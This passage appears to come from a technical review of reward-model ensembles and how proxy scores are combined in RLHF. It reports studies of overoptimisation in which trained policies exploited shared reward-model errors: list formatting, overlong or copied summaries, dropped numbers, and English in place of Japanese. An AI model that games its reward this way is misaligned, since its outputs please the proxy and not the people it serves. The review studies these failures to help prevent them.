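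The variance rule's score of −3.92 is lower than any proxy's score, and Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify such a value. The rule would prefer an output that all ten proxies rate at −2, although nobody consulting the proxies would choose it, because two rate the outputs equally and eight rate that one 4 points lower. The rule does this because raising one proxy's score increases the mean but can increase the penalty by more. With c = 1/(2b), the penalty increases by more whenever that score is already more than b above the mean. In the example, the eight high scores are 0.8 above the mean, which is more than b when b = 0.25 but not when b = 1.

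Financial economists know this flaw from portfolio theory, where investors weigh average return against variance. According to *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (2025), mean–variance efficiency "does not always prefer more to less". *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (2023) notes that a standard-deviation penalty has the same defect. For instance, if eight proxies gave an output −2 and two gave it 2, the mean minus the standard deviation would be −2.8, lower than any individual score. The portfolio paper's remedy is to set aside part of the highest returns whenever doing so improves the result. In the ten-proxy example with b = 0.25, where eight scores are 2 and two are −2, lowering the eight high scores to −0.75 raises the combined score from −3.92 to −1.5, which is above the minimum and close to the formula's −1.60.

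The variance also ignores the direction of disagreement. Suppose eight proxies give an output 0.4 and two give it 4.4. The mean and variance are the same as for the disputed output, so the variance rule with b = 1 again gives −0.08. The formula gives this output 0.62 and the disputed output −0.46. It penalizes two unusually high scores less than two unusually low ones, which makes sense if the aim is to avoid bad outputs.

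### How much pessimism?

The choice of b matters at least as much as the choice of rule. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the coefficient of the KL penalty that already holds the policy near its starting point, though they acknowledge that the two numbers serve different purposes and need not be equal. This looks like a risky default. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in some of their experiments, which would make c = 50, but they report c values of 0.1 and 0.5 for their main results. With c = 50, the disputed output would score −126.8 under the variance rule, and the penalty would outweigh any difference in quality. The formula would give −1.98, which is at least within the range of the proxies' scores.

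Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about the finer shape of a distribution. Even the variance is hard to estimate from five proxies, with a typical relative error of 71%. They also divide by J − 1 instead of J when estimating it, which would lower the table's −0.08 to −0.22 and its −3.92 to −4.49. Their recommendation is reasonable if the scores are roughly normally distributed. If the scores form two clusters, as in the example, using the formula directly is safer because its result always lies between the minimum and the mean. That result is still sensitive to a single very low score when b is small.

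A developer also has to consider what happens if the two dissenters are wrong. Suppose one camp has scored the disputed output correctly and the rival really is worth 1. If the eight are right, the rules that choose the rival lose 1 point of quality. If the two are right, the mean and the median lose 3 points by choosing the disputed output. The disputed output is therefore the better choice on average if the dissenters have less than a 25% chance of being right.

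The mean gives a disputed answer the score that would be correct if the dissenting proxies had a 20% chance of being right, which is their share of the votes. The formula gives it the score that would be correct if the chance were 62% at b = 1, or 90% at b = 0.25. These figures may be too high for an ordinary answer but about right for one found by a long search, which favours answers that many proxies overrate. The developer can estimate the actual chance by checking a sample of disputed outputs against an external anchor. If the same two proxies are repeatedly wrong, a cautious rule will keep losing a point on each such choice, and retraining or removing those proxies works better than changing b.

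### Outputs that every proxy overrates

Suppose that all ten proxies give an output a score of 2, although its true quality is −2. The mean, median and minimum are all 2, and so is any weighted mean, because the weights add up to one. The variance and standard deviation are zero, so a penalty based on either subtracts nothing. The formula gives −b log(exp(−2/b)) = 2 for every value of b. Each rule therefore ranks this output above the rival with a true quality of 1.

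Eisenstein and colleagues report a case in which every reward model in an ensemble gave a positive score to a long-winded chatbot reply that did not answer the user. A more elaborate rule for combining the scores would not have helped because, as the previous section showed, no calculation that uses only the scores can reveal an error that all the proxies share.

The adversary in Hahami and colleagues' derivation cannot lower the score here either. When every proxy gives a score of 2, p puts all its probability on 2, and moving any of it to a lower score incurs an infinite KL penalty. The adversary could lower the score only if p already gave some probability to all the proxies being wrong together, and a developer would need evidence from outside the ensemble to know how much.

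## Experiments with ensembles of reward models

How much an ensemble helps depends on how much of their error its members share on the outputs that a policy finds during optimisation. Two teams first measured this for language models in 2023. Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles with a pessimistic rule almost eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce overoptimisation but don't prevent some exploits. Both teams used models that are small and old by today's standards, but most later experiments have been variations on theirs.

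### Five reward models from one network

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-reward-model experiment with openly available models. Their gold model, the target for the proxies, was a reward model with 7 billion parameters trained on human preferences. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters generated two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled one answer in each pair as better. The researchers then trained five proxy reward models on these labels with the same settings. The proxies had 44 million parameters each in most experiments and differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. Such an ensemble takes little compute to make because all its members start from one pretrained network.

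Human annotators disagree on about a quarter of comparisons or more, so the team also ran every experiment with 25% of the labels flipped. They then tried best-of-n with n up to 12,500, which gives a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. Compared with the average result from using each of the five members alone, the ensemble raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The team tested three rules for combining the members' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With clean labels, the gold score never fell with any of these rules. With noisy labels, it eventually fell with the mean, but not with the two more pessimistic rules.

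Reinforcement learning was a harder test. Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of λ = 0.01, stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, stopping it took a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. The two penalties differ in strength by much more than the factor of 20 between their coefficients. Under the best policy for λ = 0.2, a one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by about 150. For λ = 0.01 the factor is e¹⁰⁰, so the smaller penalty barely restrains the policy.

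The team also tracked how much the five members disagreed during reinforcement learning. When the policy trained on their mean score, the variance between their scores nearly tripled with clean labels and rose about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. With a variance penalty and noisy labels, it rose by only about 20%. The policy trained on the mean was evidently moving towards outputs that some members overrated and others did not. As expected in that situation, pessimistic rules did better than the mean.

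Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but five did about as well as four, as one would expect if the models' errors were substantially correlated. Ensembles still helped with more training data and with proxy reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as large as the policy.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that reward models from one pretrained network would be too similar. To test this, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seed, which set their initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text they saw. They then fine-tuned each network five times, with different seeds, for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising news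 articles without adding anything false. That gave 25 reward models per task and size. From these they could build ensembles of five whose members differed in pretraining, or whose members shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning.

The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, so a developer who checked only that would not have seen how often they disagreed. The largest models for Reddit summaries predicted people's choices with an average accuracy of 71.4%, and the standard deviation between models was only 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 candidates, they picked different ones more than half the time, both for Reddit summaries and for assistant replies.

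The team then used one reward model to select the best of n candidates and scored the selection with the others. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network gave it higher scores than those from other networks. Much of its apparent quality therefore came from errors that originated in pretraining and were shared by related reward models. The gap persisted at 3 billion parameters. During reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of the policy's outputs also increasingly diverged, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and they diverged most between models with different pretraining.

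Different pretraining seeds also gave better results than different fine-tuning seeds. In a best-of-n test on Reddit summaries, a larger T5 reward model compared each chosen summary with one from the starting policy. Summaries chosen by a single reward model of the largest size won 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and one with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. Compared with the single model, the first ensemble had about a seventh fewer losses and the second about a third fewer.

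The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so it might share their errors. The team therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those data, to pick the better output. In best-of-n, ensembles again did better than single reward models. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining again did better than the other kind on Reddit summaries, but the difference was not significant for assistant replies. In reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimisation than the T5 model's scores did, which suggests that an evaluator trained on the proxies' own data can make an ensemble look safer than it is.

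Even by the T5 model's scores, ensembles did not always prevent overoptimisation in reinforcement learning. Overoptimisation was most common with single reward models and still frequent with ensembles whose members shared their pretraining. When the members had different pretraining, it occurred only at the smallest model size. The rule for combining scores made little difference. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall, although cautious rules did slightly better than the mean on Reddit summaries when the reward models were smaller.

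### Exploits that survived the ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways the trained policies' outputs had drifted far from the human data, and found five. They compared policies trained on the mean of a pretraining ensemble with policies trained on its individual members.

After training on the ensemble, about half of the assistant's replies were formatted as lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and shared twice as much text with the original post, although the preference data showed only a slight preference for longer summaries and for copying. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with few claims is unlikely to contain a false one. This may be why ensembles helped little on the news task.

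The list format is a less clear case of shared error than the others. Only three of the five members produced a similar rise when the policy trained on each one alone. High scores from a majority may therefore have raised the mean, and a rule that let a minority veto those scores might have worked better. The experiment does not settle this, because a reward model may overrate lists even if the policy trained on it never discovered them.

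To explain why the members agreed about outputs so unlike their training data, Eisenstein and colleagues point to earlier work showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data. If all the members have learned that longer outputs are slightly better, they may all extend that trend in the same direction.

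A small invented example shows how little a pessimistic rule then helps. Suppose that each extra sentence adds 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05 or 1.1 points to a summary's score, depending on the reward model, although in truth summaries stop improving after two extra sentences. With L extra sentences, the rules give:

- mean: L
- minimum: 0.9L
- mean minus standard deviation: 0.93L
- mean minus half the variance: L − 0.0025L²

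The first three rise without limit, while the last peaks at 200 extra sentences. Disagreement grows with length, but the score grows much faster, and the policy goes badly wrong long before the penalty takes effect.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions. In both, ensembles beat single reward models, and Coste and colleagues also saw overoptimisation in reinforcement learning until they added a KL penalty. However, the studies' designs differed in several ways that affect how much error the proxies share and whether anyone would notice it.

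| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of preference labels | Gold reward model, with or without 25% flipped | People |
| Difference between members | Fine-tuning seed | Pretraining or fine-tuning seed |
| Size of reward models | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 220 million to 3 billion |
| Largest best-of-n | 12,500 | 64 |
| Evaluation | The gold model that supplied the labels | Larger reward model, PaLM 2, inspection of outputs |
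| Reinforcement learning | Scores recorded as training went on | Trained roughly to convergence for each KL penalty |

The source of the labels probably matters most. In the first study, the gold model was both the labeller and the target, so the clean labels could not be biased relative to the target. The flipped labels added noise, but no systematic preference for long or confident answers. An ensemble can remove much of the error caused by such noise, because that error depends heavily on how each member happened to fit the data. Labels from people can also contain systematic preferences, which every member learns.

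The evaluations also differed in which failures they could detect. A gold score only measures how well an ensemble recovers the labeller's preferences. Inspecting the outputs, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, can show that optimising a policy far enough for those preferences produces results nobody wanted.

Eisenstein and colleagues stress the human labels and the length of training. With longer training, a policy might find higher-scoring outputs at the same KL divergence, so scores recorded partway through a run may understate overoptimisation. Search depth cannot explain the difference in best-of-n, because the team that reported less overoptimisation searched much further, to 8.4 nats, compared with 3.2 for n = 64.

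The size of the reward models may also be part of the explanation. The first team's models were 60% to 75% accurate, and much of the error in a network of 44 million parameters may depend on its seed. Averaging is good at removing such error. An effect of size would also fit the slight advantage that cautious rules had with smaller reward models in the second study.

### Averaging parameters instead of scores

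Scoring every output with five reward models takes five times as much compute as using one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) proposes averaging the parameters of several reward models into a single network, which scores each output once.

It is not obvious that this should work, since a network's output is not a simple function of its parameters. It does work approximately if the reward models lie close together. Let θᵢ be the parameters of reward model i and θ̄ their average. For small differences,

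score(θᵢ) ≈ score(θ̄) + gradient × (θᵢ − θ̄)

Averaging both sides over the reward models removes the last term, because deviations from an average sum to zero. The merged network's score is therefore close to the mean of the separate scores, with an error that depends on the squared distances between the models.

Reward models that start from one pretrained network usually have weights close enough to average. Those with separate pretraining generally do not. They may perform similar computations with their internal units in a different order, and averaging would then blend unrelated units. Eisenstein and colleagues note that work on weight averaging had covered only reward models with the same pretraining. Weight averaging is thus easiest to apply to the ensembles whose members share the most error.

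Merging reward models also discards information about where they disagree. A merged network gives one score per output, so a developer cannot take the lowest of several scores, subtract a penalty for variance, or pick out outputs the models disagree on for people to check. Keeping the separate models and running them on a sample of outputs would recover some of this information with modest extra computation.

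Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, developed a variant of merging in which the parts train together first. They copied some layers of one network eight times, trained the copies as "experts" that specialise in different inputs, and merged them into a single reward model of ordinary size. One expert was always active and had a fixed weight in the merger. They compared this method, using a network of 1.1 billion parameters, with a *WARM*-style merger of three reward models and with four-member ensembles that used the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty. In reinforcement learning, versions trained with four or six experts active in addition to the one that was always active generally reached higher gold scores than all of these.

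The gold score still fell after its peak, and the result depended on the weight of the permanent expert. When that weight was 0.1, the proxy score kept rising late in training while the gold score declined. The gold model was also trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so it was poorly suited to detecting the annotators' errors. Some of the reward models were also weak. In a separate accuracy test with a 0.5-billion-parameter network, an ordinary reward model picked the less harmful answer only 38.6% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

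### Making disputed rewards count for less

Instead of lowering the score of a disputed output, a developer can make it costlier for the policy to move towards that output. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply the KL penalty on each answer by the variance of the ensemble's scores for it. The policy then trains for the average of

score − β × variance × log(new probability / old probability)

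where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the ensemble agrees about an answer, the policy can raise its probability cheaply.

Banerjee and colleagues give the best policy as the starting policy with each probability multiplied by exp(score/(β × variance)), then rescaled. This cannot be right, because adding a constant to every score should not change the best policy. Take two equally likely answers with equal scores and variances of 1 and 9, and let β = 1. If both answers score 1, the formula gives the less disputed one a probability of 71%. If both score −1, it gives that answer only 29% and so favours the disputed one. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero, with a multiplier m to make the probabilities sum to one, gives instead

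new probability = old probability × exp[(score − m)/(β × variance) − 1]

Adding a constant to the scores now adds the same constant to m, and the less disputed answer gets 78% in both cases. The slip does not affect the experiments, which trained on the objective directly.

In the main experiment, the team trained ten reward models, each with 2 billion parameters, on the same preference data with the same settings. They then trained 160 policies from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, half with the ordinary penalty and half with the variance-weighted one. Both groups used the mean of the ten scores as their reward, so the experiment tests the effect of adding the variance rather than the effect of using an ensemble. A larger reward model with 8 billion parameters served as the target.

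The average results were statistically indistinguishable (0.31 with the ordinary penalty and 0.34 with the weighted one), but the weighted penalty made them much more consistent. The variance between policies fell from 0.076 to 0.012, and the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting policy fell from 29% to 5%. That is a considerable benefit for a developer who can do only one training run, even if the expected result is the same.

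Part of the benefit may come from the policy moving less from its starting point. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the variance-aware policy is no more likely than the ordinary one to end up worse than the starting policy, but they confine it to a region no larger than the ordinary one's. They also assume that errors are normally distributed, average zero for every answer, and are independent between answers. Under those assumptions no kind of answer is systematically overrated, so the theorem does not cover the errors that favor lists and overlong summaries.

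The weighted penalty also did better in further experiments with Mistral 7B and a smaller Qwen model, but these did not use an ensemble. Instead, a single language model gave each text a range of scores, the training reward was a random number from that range, and the "true" reward was its midpoint. The stated uncertainty was therefore correct by construction, whereas disagreement between real reward models may not match the actual uncertainty. The runs still show that the method, like other cautious rules, helps most when some outputs are much more uncertain than others. With scores between 1 and 100, ordinary training produced 4.5 times as much variance between policies as the weighted penalty. The ratio fell to 1.8 with scores between 1 and 10, which made the uncertainty more uniform across texts.

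Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides values by their uncertainty instead. The method does not train language models. It applies to agents that estimate the long-run value of each action, and in the basic experiments an agent chooses actions by

mean value / (1 + λ × [α × model disagreement + β × annotator disagreement])

where λ, α and β are adjustable weights. The model disagreement is the standard deviation between five value estimates, and the annotator disagreement is the standard deviation between three simulated annotators' ratings.

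Division works as intended only for positive values. Suppose one action has a value of −2 with no disagreement, and another has a mean value of −4 with enough disagreement to make the denominator 4. The second action's adjusted value is −1, so the agent prefers an action that is both worse and less certain. Singha's proofs that the adjustment behaves well assume values of zero or more. Reward model scores have no natural zero, so a developer would have to make sure they met this condition before applying the adjustment.

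In a 10 × 10 grid, a goal was worth 10 points and three traps offered a misleading reward of 4. Over the last 100 episodes of training, an ordinary agent visited the traps about 4,290 times and the discounting agent 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%. The average reward per episode fell from 166 to 1.2. Singha explains that the low reward is intended, because the agent gives up the traps' rewards. But 274 visits at 4 points each come to about 11 points per episode, so an average of 1.2 suggests that the agent rarely collected the 10 points at the goal. It seems to have learned to avoid the traps mostly by achieving little. Another set of results for a grid of the same size gives 141 and 10 visits, so the scale of the original problem is uncertain.

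The method explicitly assumes that the reward has larger errors only where the models or the annotators disagree more. The overlong summaries in the 2023 experiments are a counterexample, because the reward models there made the same error.

### An audit with exact answers

Most of these experiments used a learned model as the target, and such a model may share the proxies' errors. Afrin and Shihab avoided this in an audit on school mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 solutions to each of 320 problems, and five reward models scored them. The audit covered all 31 possible panels, from single reward models to the full five, so the comparison of panel sizes did not depend on which reward models were in a panel. They used 120 problems to fit the rules and kept another 120 for the final test.

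On average, the full panel chose a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The panel's winning score also overstated quality by 0.107 less than a single judge's (interval 0.080 to 0.139). The panel therefore clearly reduced overstatement, but was only slightly better at choosing correct solutions.

The task was hard for every rule. Of the 120 test problems, 44 had at least one correct solution among the 32 candidates. The mean of the five judges picked a correct solution for 12 problems. The minimum, a variance-style penalty and a covariance-weighted mean each did so for 13, CARE for 11, and the judge that had done best on the earlier problems for 9. None of these differences from the mean was statistically reliable. Only the covariance-weighted mean kept overstatement as low as the plain mean did, so pessimism brought no advantage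 here, even in reducing overstatement, where one would most expect it to help.

The audit covers one task and one very weak policy, which solved about 3% of the problems per attempt. It was therefore unlikely to detect the advantage of a rule that is better at telling excellent answers from good ones.

In an earlier run, Afrin and Shihab used open-ended scores, with a separate reward model as the target and judges from three model families. A panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, close to the 1.6 in the worked example with a correlation of 0.5. Moving from one judge to four cut overstatement by 33% with one policy and 46% with another, compared with 31% in the example. The gap in quality between the chosen answer and the best of the 32 candidates shrank by only 10% and 16%. The simple arithmetic therefore predicted the fall in overstatement fairly well, but the improvement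 in the chosen answers less well. Afrin and Shihab tested only one or two sets of judges at each panel size, and noise in the target would have made the judges look more alike than they were.

### From small models to large ones

Afrin and Shihab say they have not established whether their results extend to frontier-size models, and the same is true of the other experiments here. Coste and colleagues' policy had 1.4 billion parameters. Kohli tested nine judges that were much larger models, but did not optimise a policy against them.

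Large reward models seem likely to share exploits too. The exploits that small models shared came from common data and common pretraining, which large models also have, and the gap between related and unrelated reward models persisted as Eisenstein and colleagues moved from 220 million parameters to 3 billion. If more accurate models make more similar mistakes, as Goel and colleagues found, large reward models may gain less from an ensemble than small ones did. The particular exploits may well change, since developers now know to look for excessive length and needless lists.

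Successes with small models are weaker evidence than failures. A weak policy may miss an exploit because it cannot produce the required output. For example, a policy that never writes lists cannot exploit a reward model that overrates them. A stronger policy searches a wider range of outputs, including some that score well on every proxy and that a small model could not have written. The lack of overoptimisation in best-of-12,500 sampling from a 1.4-billion-parameter model is therefore weak evidence that a current model would not overoptimise against the same ensemble.

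The numerical settings are the least likely to transfer, because a KL coefficient of 0.01 and a variance penalty of 0.5 suited one set of reward models with one scale of scores. A developer with larger models has to choose both again, using evidence of quality from outside the ensemble.

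## Combining proxies for different values

The reward models in those experiments were all supposed to measure the same thing. A developer who wants a chatbot to be helpful and safe needs a proxy for each value, and combining the proxies' scores sets a trade-off between the values instead of cancelling errors.

### What a weighted sum commits a developer to

The usual way to combine different values is a weighted sum:

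combined score = w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × safety

The ratio of the weights is a fixed exchange rate between the values. With equal weights, one extra point of helpfulness makes up for a lost point of safety, whether safety drops from 9 to 8 or from 1 to 0. Developers can set this rate without meaning to. For example, averaging five helpfulness models and one safety model as a single ensemble gives helpfulness five sixths of the weight.

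The invented answers below have accurate scores on scales from 0 to 10. The last column shows a threshold rule, which rejects any answer with a safety score below 3 and ranks the rest by helpfulness.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Product | Minimum | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 2 | rejected |
| B | 8 | 3 | 11 | 24 | 3 | 8 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 11 | 28 | 4 | 7 |
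| D | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 | 5 |

Each rule has a different winner. Under the *sum*, A wins despite its poor safety. Reward-model scores usually have no upper limit, so an optimiser that could raise helpfulness to 13 would beat all four answers even if safety fell to 0. C wins once safety has more than 1.5 times the weight of helpfulness, and D wins once it has more than twice the weight. B never wins, whatever the weights, although no other answer is at least as good on both values. A coin toss between A and C gives the same average safety as B and slightly more helpfulness, so either A or C always has a higher weighted sum than B.

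Under the *product*, the exchange rate depends on how much of each value an answer already has. Near A, a small gain in safety makes up for a loss of helpfulness five times as large, while near D the two trade one for one. Ranking by the product is equivalent to ranking by the sum of the logarithms, which is concave, meaning that each further point of a value adds less than the one before. An answer with no safety at all gets a product of zero, however helpful it is. The product makes sense only if a score of zero means that the value is absent, but a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every safety score makes A the winner, and two negative scores multiply to a positive one.

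The *minimum* ignores every value except the one with the lowest score. For example, D would beat an answer that scores 10 for helpfulness and 4.9 for safety. When all the proxies measure a single value, taking the minimum guards against overrating. When they measure different values, it implies that an answer is only as good as its worst quality. Few developers believe this about qualities such as safety and wit.

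A *threshold* suits a value with a lowest acceptable level. It gives no credit for exceeding that level, and errors near it matter a great deal, because a search for helpfulness will favour answers whose safety scores only just reach the threshold by mistake. It also matters whether the threshold applies to each answer or to a policy's average. A policy that gives A half the time and C half the time has an average safety of 3, which meets a threshold on the average even though half its answers fall below it.

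### Diminishing returns

A weighted sum can be the right choice even when it leads to extreme behaviour. Stuart Armstrong (2019) argues this in *When Goodharting is optimal*, using the example of a robot on a row of squares. One reward function rewards each turn spent on the left square, and another rewards each turn spent on the right. The robot cannot find out which is correct, but it considers the left one slightly more likely. It should therefore go left and stay there forever to maximise expected reward.

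Suppose a person cares only about the right-hand square and does not know in advance which square the robot will think likelier. That person should still prefer this policy to one that moves back and forth, because the robot earns nothing while it crosses the middle. This holds even though the policy looks like a typical Goodhart failure, since a tiny difference in probability determines what the robot does. The arithmetic is the same for a designer who wants both rewards, with weights in place of probabilities.

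Compromise becomes the best policy when returns diminish. Suppose that a turns on a square are worth aᵏ in total, and that the left reward function is correct with probability p. If we ignore the turns spent walking, the best division of time is

turns on left / turns on right = [p/(1 − p)]^(1/(1 − k))

With p = 0.51 and k = 1, the robot should spend all its time on the left. That share falls to 98% at k = 0.99, 60% at k = 0.9, and 52% at k = 0.5. Armstrong thinks people fear extreme outcomes because they know, at least tacitly, that their own values have diminishing returns. For example, a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both.

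A commenter on the post objected that the exact shape of the returns may be hard to infer, and that a wrong guess can bring back a milder version of the original problem. The figures above support this, since moving k from 0.99 to 0.9 turns a near-total commitment into a fairly even split. It is hard to imagine what evidence about human values would distinguish the two values of k. Averaging over several possible shapes may not help, because those with the most slowly diminishing returns will tend to dominate. Armstrong replied that a designer could rescale them to prevent this, but he concedes in the post that all the standard ways of rescaling introduce small distortions.

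If some available policies do well on both values, maximizing a weighted sum will select one of them, and small mistakes in the weights do little harm. If the only compromises are mixtures of extremes, a small change in the weights can switch the result from one extreme to the other. Armstrong also requires that the right reward function be among the candidates and not receive a low probability just because it is complicated. He considers this the hardest condition to secure.

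### Constraints in place of fixed weights

Even if the proxies are weighted correctly against each other, each may become unreliable at a different level of optimisation. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* by training GPT-2 to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One of the two rewards, METEOR, compared the wording of the model's reply with that of a person's actual reply. The other used a classifier to check whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question.

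The target was an average of six automatic measures of text, three for overlap with the person's reply and three for diversity. No people rated the replies. The team deliberately chose measures that would eventually fall as either reward was optimised, so the experiment can only compare ways of dealing with such falls and cannot show how common they are.

When a policy trained on one reward alone, without a KL penalty, the evaluation score rose and then fell. The team called the turning point a *proxy point*. They also fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards. Its peak, at 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR, differed from the proxy points they found for each reward separately. How far a developer should push one reward therefore depends on the level of the other. The peak is only an estimate, because none of the runs reached it.

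In place of fixed weights, the most successful method used constraints:

minimise KL(new policy, reference policy), subject to average reward i = θᵢ for every i

where θᵢ is the proxy point for reward i. Training adjusts a weight for each reward as it goes along. The weight rises while the reward is below its proxy point and falls while it is above, and it can become negative, so that the policy loses by overshooting.

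Over five runs, this method achieved the best final evaluation score. A version that required each reward to be at least θᵢ came close, but it let the intent reward drift past its proxy point. Both did better than PPO with fixed weights, even though the team used ten preliminary runs to tune those weights, the same number they used to find the proxy points. The constrained method was also more stable when training lasted three times as long. Raising or lowering the thresholds by 10% made the results worse, as did using the turning points from the single-reward runs.

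With constraints, the developer does not have to choose weights but does have to set thresholds, and Moskovitz and colleagues needed repeated access to the evaluation score to find them. They also developed a variant that searches for thresholds within a single run, but it still has to query that score. For a real system, the score would have to come from new human judgements or some other external measure. Both rewards in the experiment measured similarity to the same human reply, so they were less likely to conflict than helpfulness and safety are.

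### When one reward takes over

Recent work has found that the weights a developer assigns to different rewards may differ from their actual weights in training. Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt. It calculates each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely. When there are several rewards, developers commonly add them up first and then normalise the total.

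Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved that this gives the most influence to the reward that varies most. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, then

correlation of reward i with the advantage = (standard deviation of reward i) / (standard deviation of the total)

Suppose two uncorrelated rewards have equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total has a standard deviation of √26, about 5.1, so its correlations with the two rewards are 0.20 and 0.98. The policy trains almost entirely on the second reward, although nobody decided that it was more important.

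They observed the effect in translation from English into easily readable Japanese. One reward, BLEURT, measured accuracy. The other, jReadability, measured how easy the Japanese was to read, and its scores varied more. A small Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example it returned a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. A Japanese translation from a model trained with their method scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy.

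A different combination rule might not have caught this. The English sentence also has the higher product (0.56 against 0.28) and the higher minimum (0.57 against 0.40). A weighted sum would favour the Japanese translation only if accuracy had about five times the weight of readability. An accuracy threshold of 0.6 would reject the English sentence, but the underlying problem is that both proxies scored it too high. An exact check that the output is in Japanese would work better than any of these rules.

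Ichihara and colleagues instead normalise each reward separately within the group and then add the results. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each of the K rewards has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage. They tested this on five combinations of model and target language, using GPT-4o-mini to compare each trained model's translations with the original model's. Their method had the highest win rate every time, between 68% and 89%. Ordinary GRPO fell below 50% in two cases, meaning training had made the translations worse.

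Normalising each score separately and then adding the results still gives a weighted sum, with weights that depend on how much the sampled answers differ on each measure. Suppose four answers have helpfulness scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 and safety scores of 9, 9, 9 and 9.1. The safest answer leads by only 0.1, but its normalised safety score is 1.7, while the most helpful answer's normalised helpfulness score is only 1.3. A trivial difference in safety then outweighs a large one in helpfulness. Giving the measures equal influence is a sensible default when nobody knows their scales, but it does not reflect how much each value matters.

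In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose the same separate normalisation, then rescale the summed advantages across the whole training batch. They mainly argue that adding rewards before normalising them discards information. Suppose two answers are each scored on two rewards, which can be 0 or 1. If the first answer gets 0 on both, the second gets an advantage of 0.71 under GRPO whether it earns one reward or both. With separate normalisation, it gets 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both.

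They also claim that normalising each reward separately can distinguish answers with equal totals, as when one reward gives three answers 1, 1 and 0 and the other gives them 0, 0 and 1. With equal weights this claim is wrong, because the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites and cancel.

In their experiments, the method nevertheless did better than GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. On competition mathematics, where the second reward favoured short answers, accuracy was up to 6.3% higher with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and up to 2.3% higher with a 4-billion-parameter model. Other teams have since adopted it, for example in *Decomposer* (2026), which converts written music into programs, and *APE* (2026), which rewrites prompts for image generators.

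A policy can still concentrate on whichever reward is easiest to earn after the rewards are normalised. Liu and colleagues found that, when one objective was much easier than the others, the model often maximised that reward regardless of the weights. For example, writing a short answer is easier than solving a hard problem. If correctness and brevity earn one point each, a short wrong answer scores as much as a long correct one. Liu and colleagues addressed this by giving the easier reward only when the harder one reached a threshold. A short wrong answer then scores 0, a long correct one 1 and a short correct one 2. This improved performance on the priority objective more than raising its weight did, and it made the weights work more as intended.

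The remedy requires a clear order of priority and a reliable proxy for the harder objective, because an incorrect answer that passes the correctness check receives both rewards. The remedy also gives the policy nothing to learn from when every answer in a group fails.

A weighted rubric is a sum with many terms, so it can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a rubric for medical answers has 20 criteria worth one point each, one of which is that the answer must not recommend a dangerous dose. An answer that fails this criterion can still score 95%. If the rubric rewards headings and disclaimers, a policy can also raise its score by adding them without giving better advice. Awarding the other 19 points only when an answer meets the dose criterion would fix the first problem, but not the second.

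### Values that no proxy measures

The translation rewards did not directly measure whether the output was in Japanese. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens in general to things people value when an objective omits them. In its model, the world has L attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. A machine maximises a proxy that rises with each of J attributes, where J is less than L, and does not depend on the rest.

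Their first theorem holds that, if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that an omitted attribute is still above its minimum.
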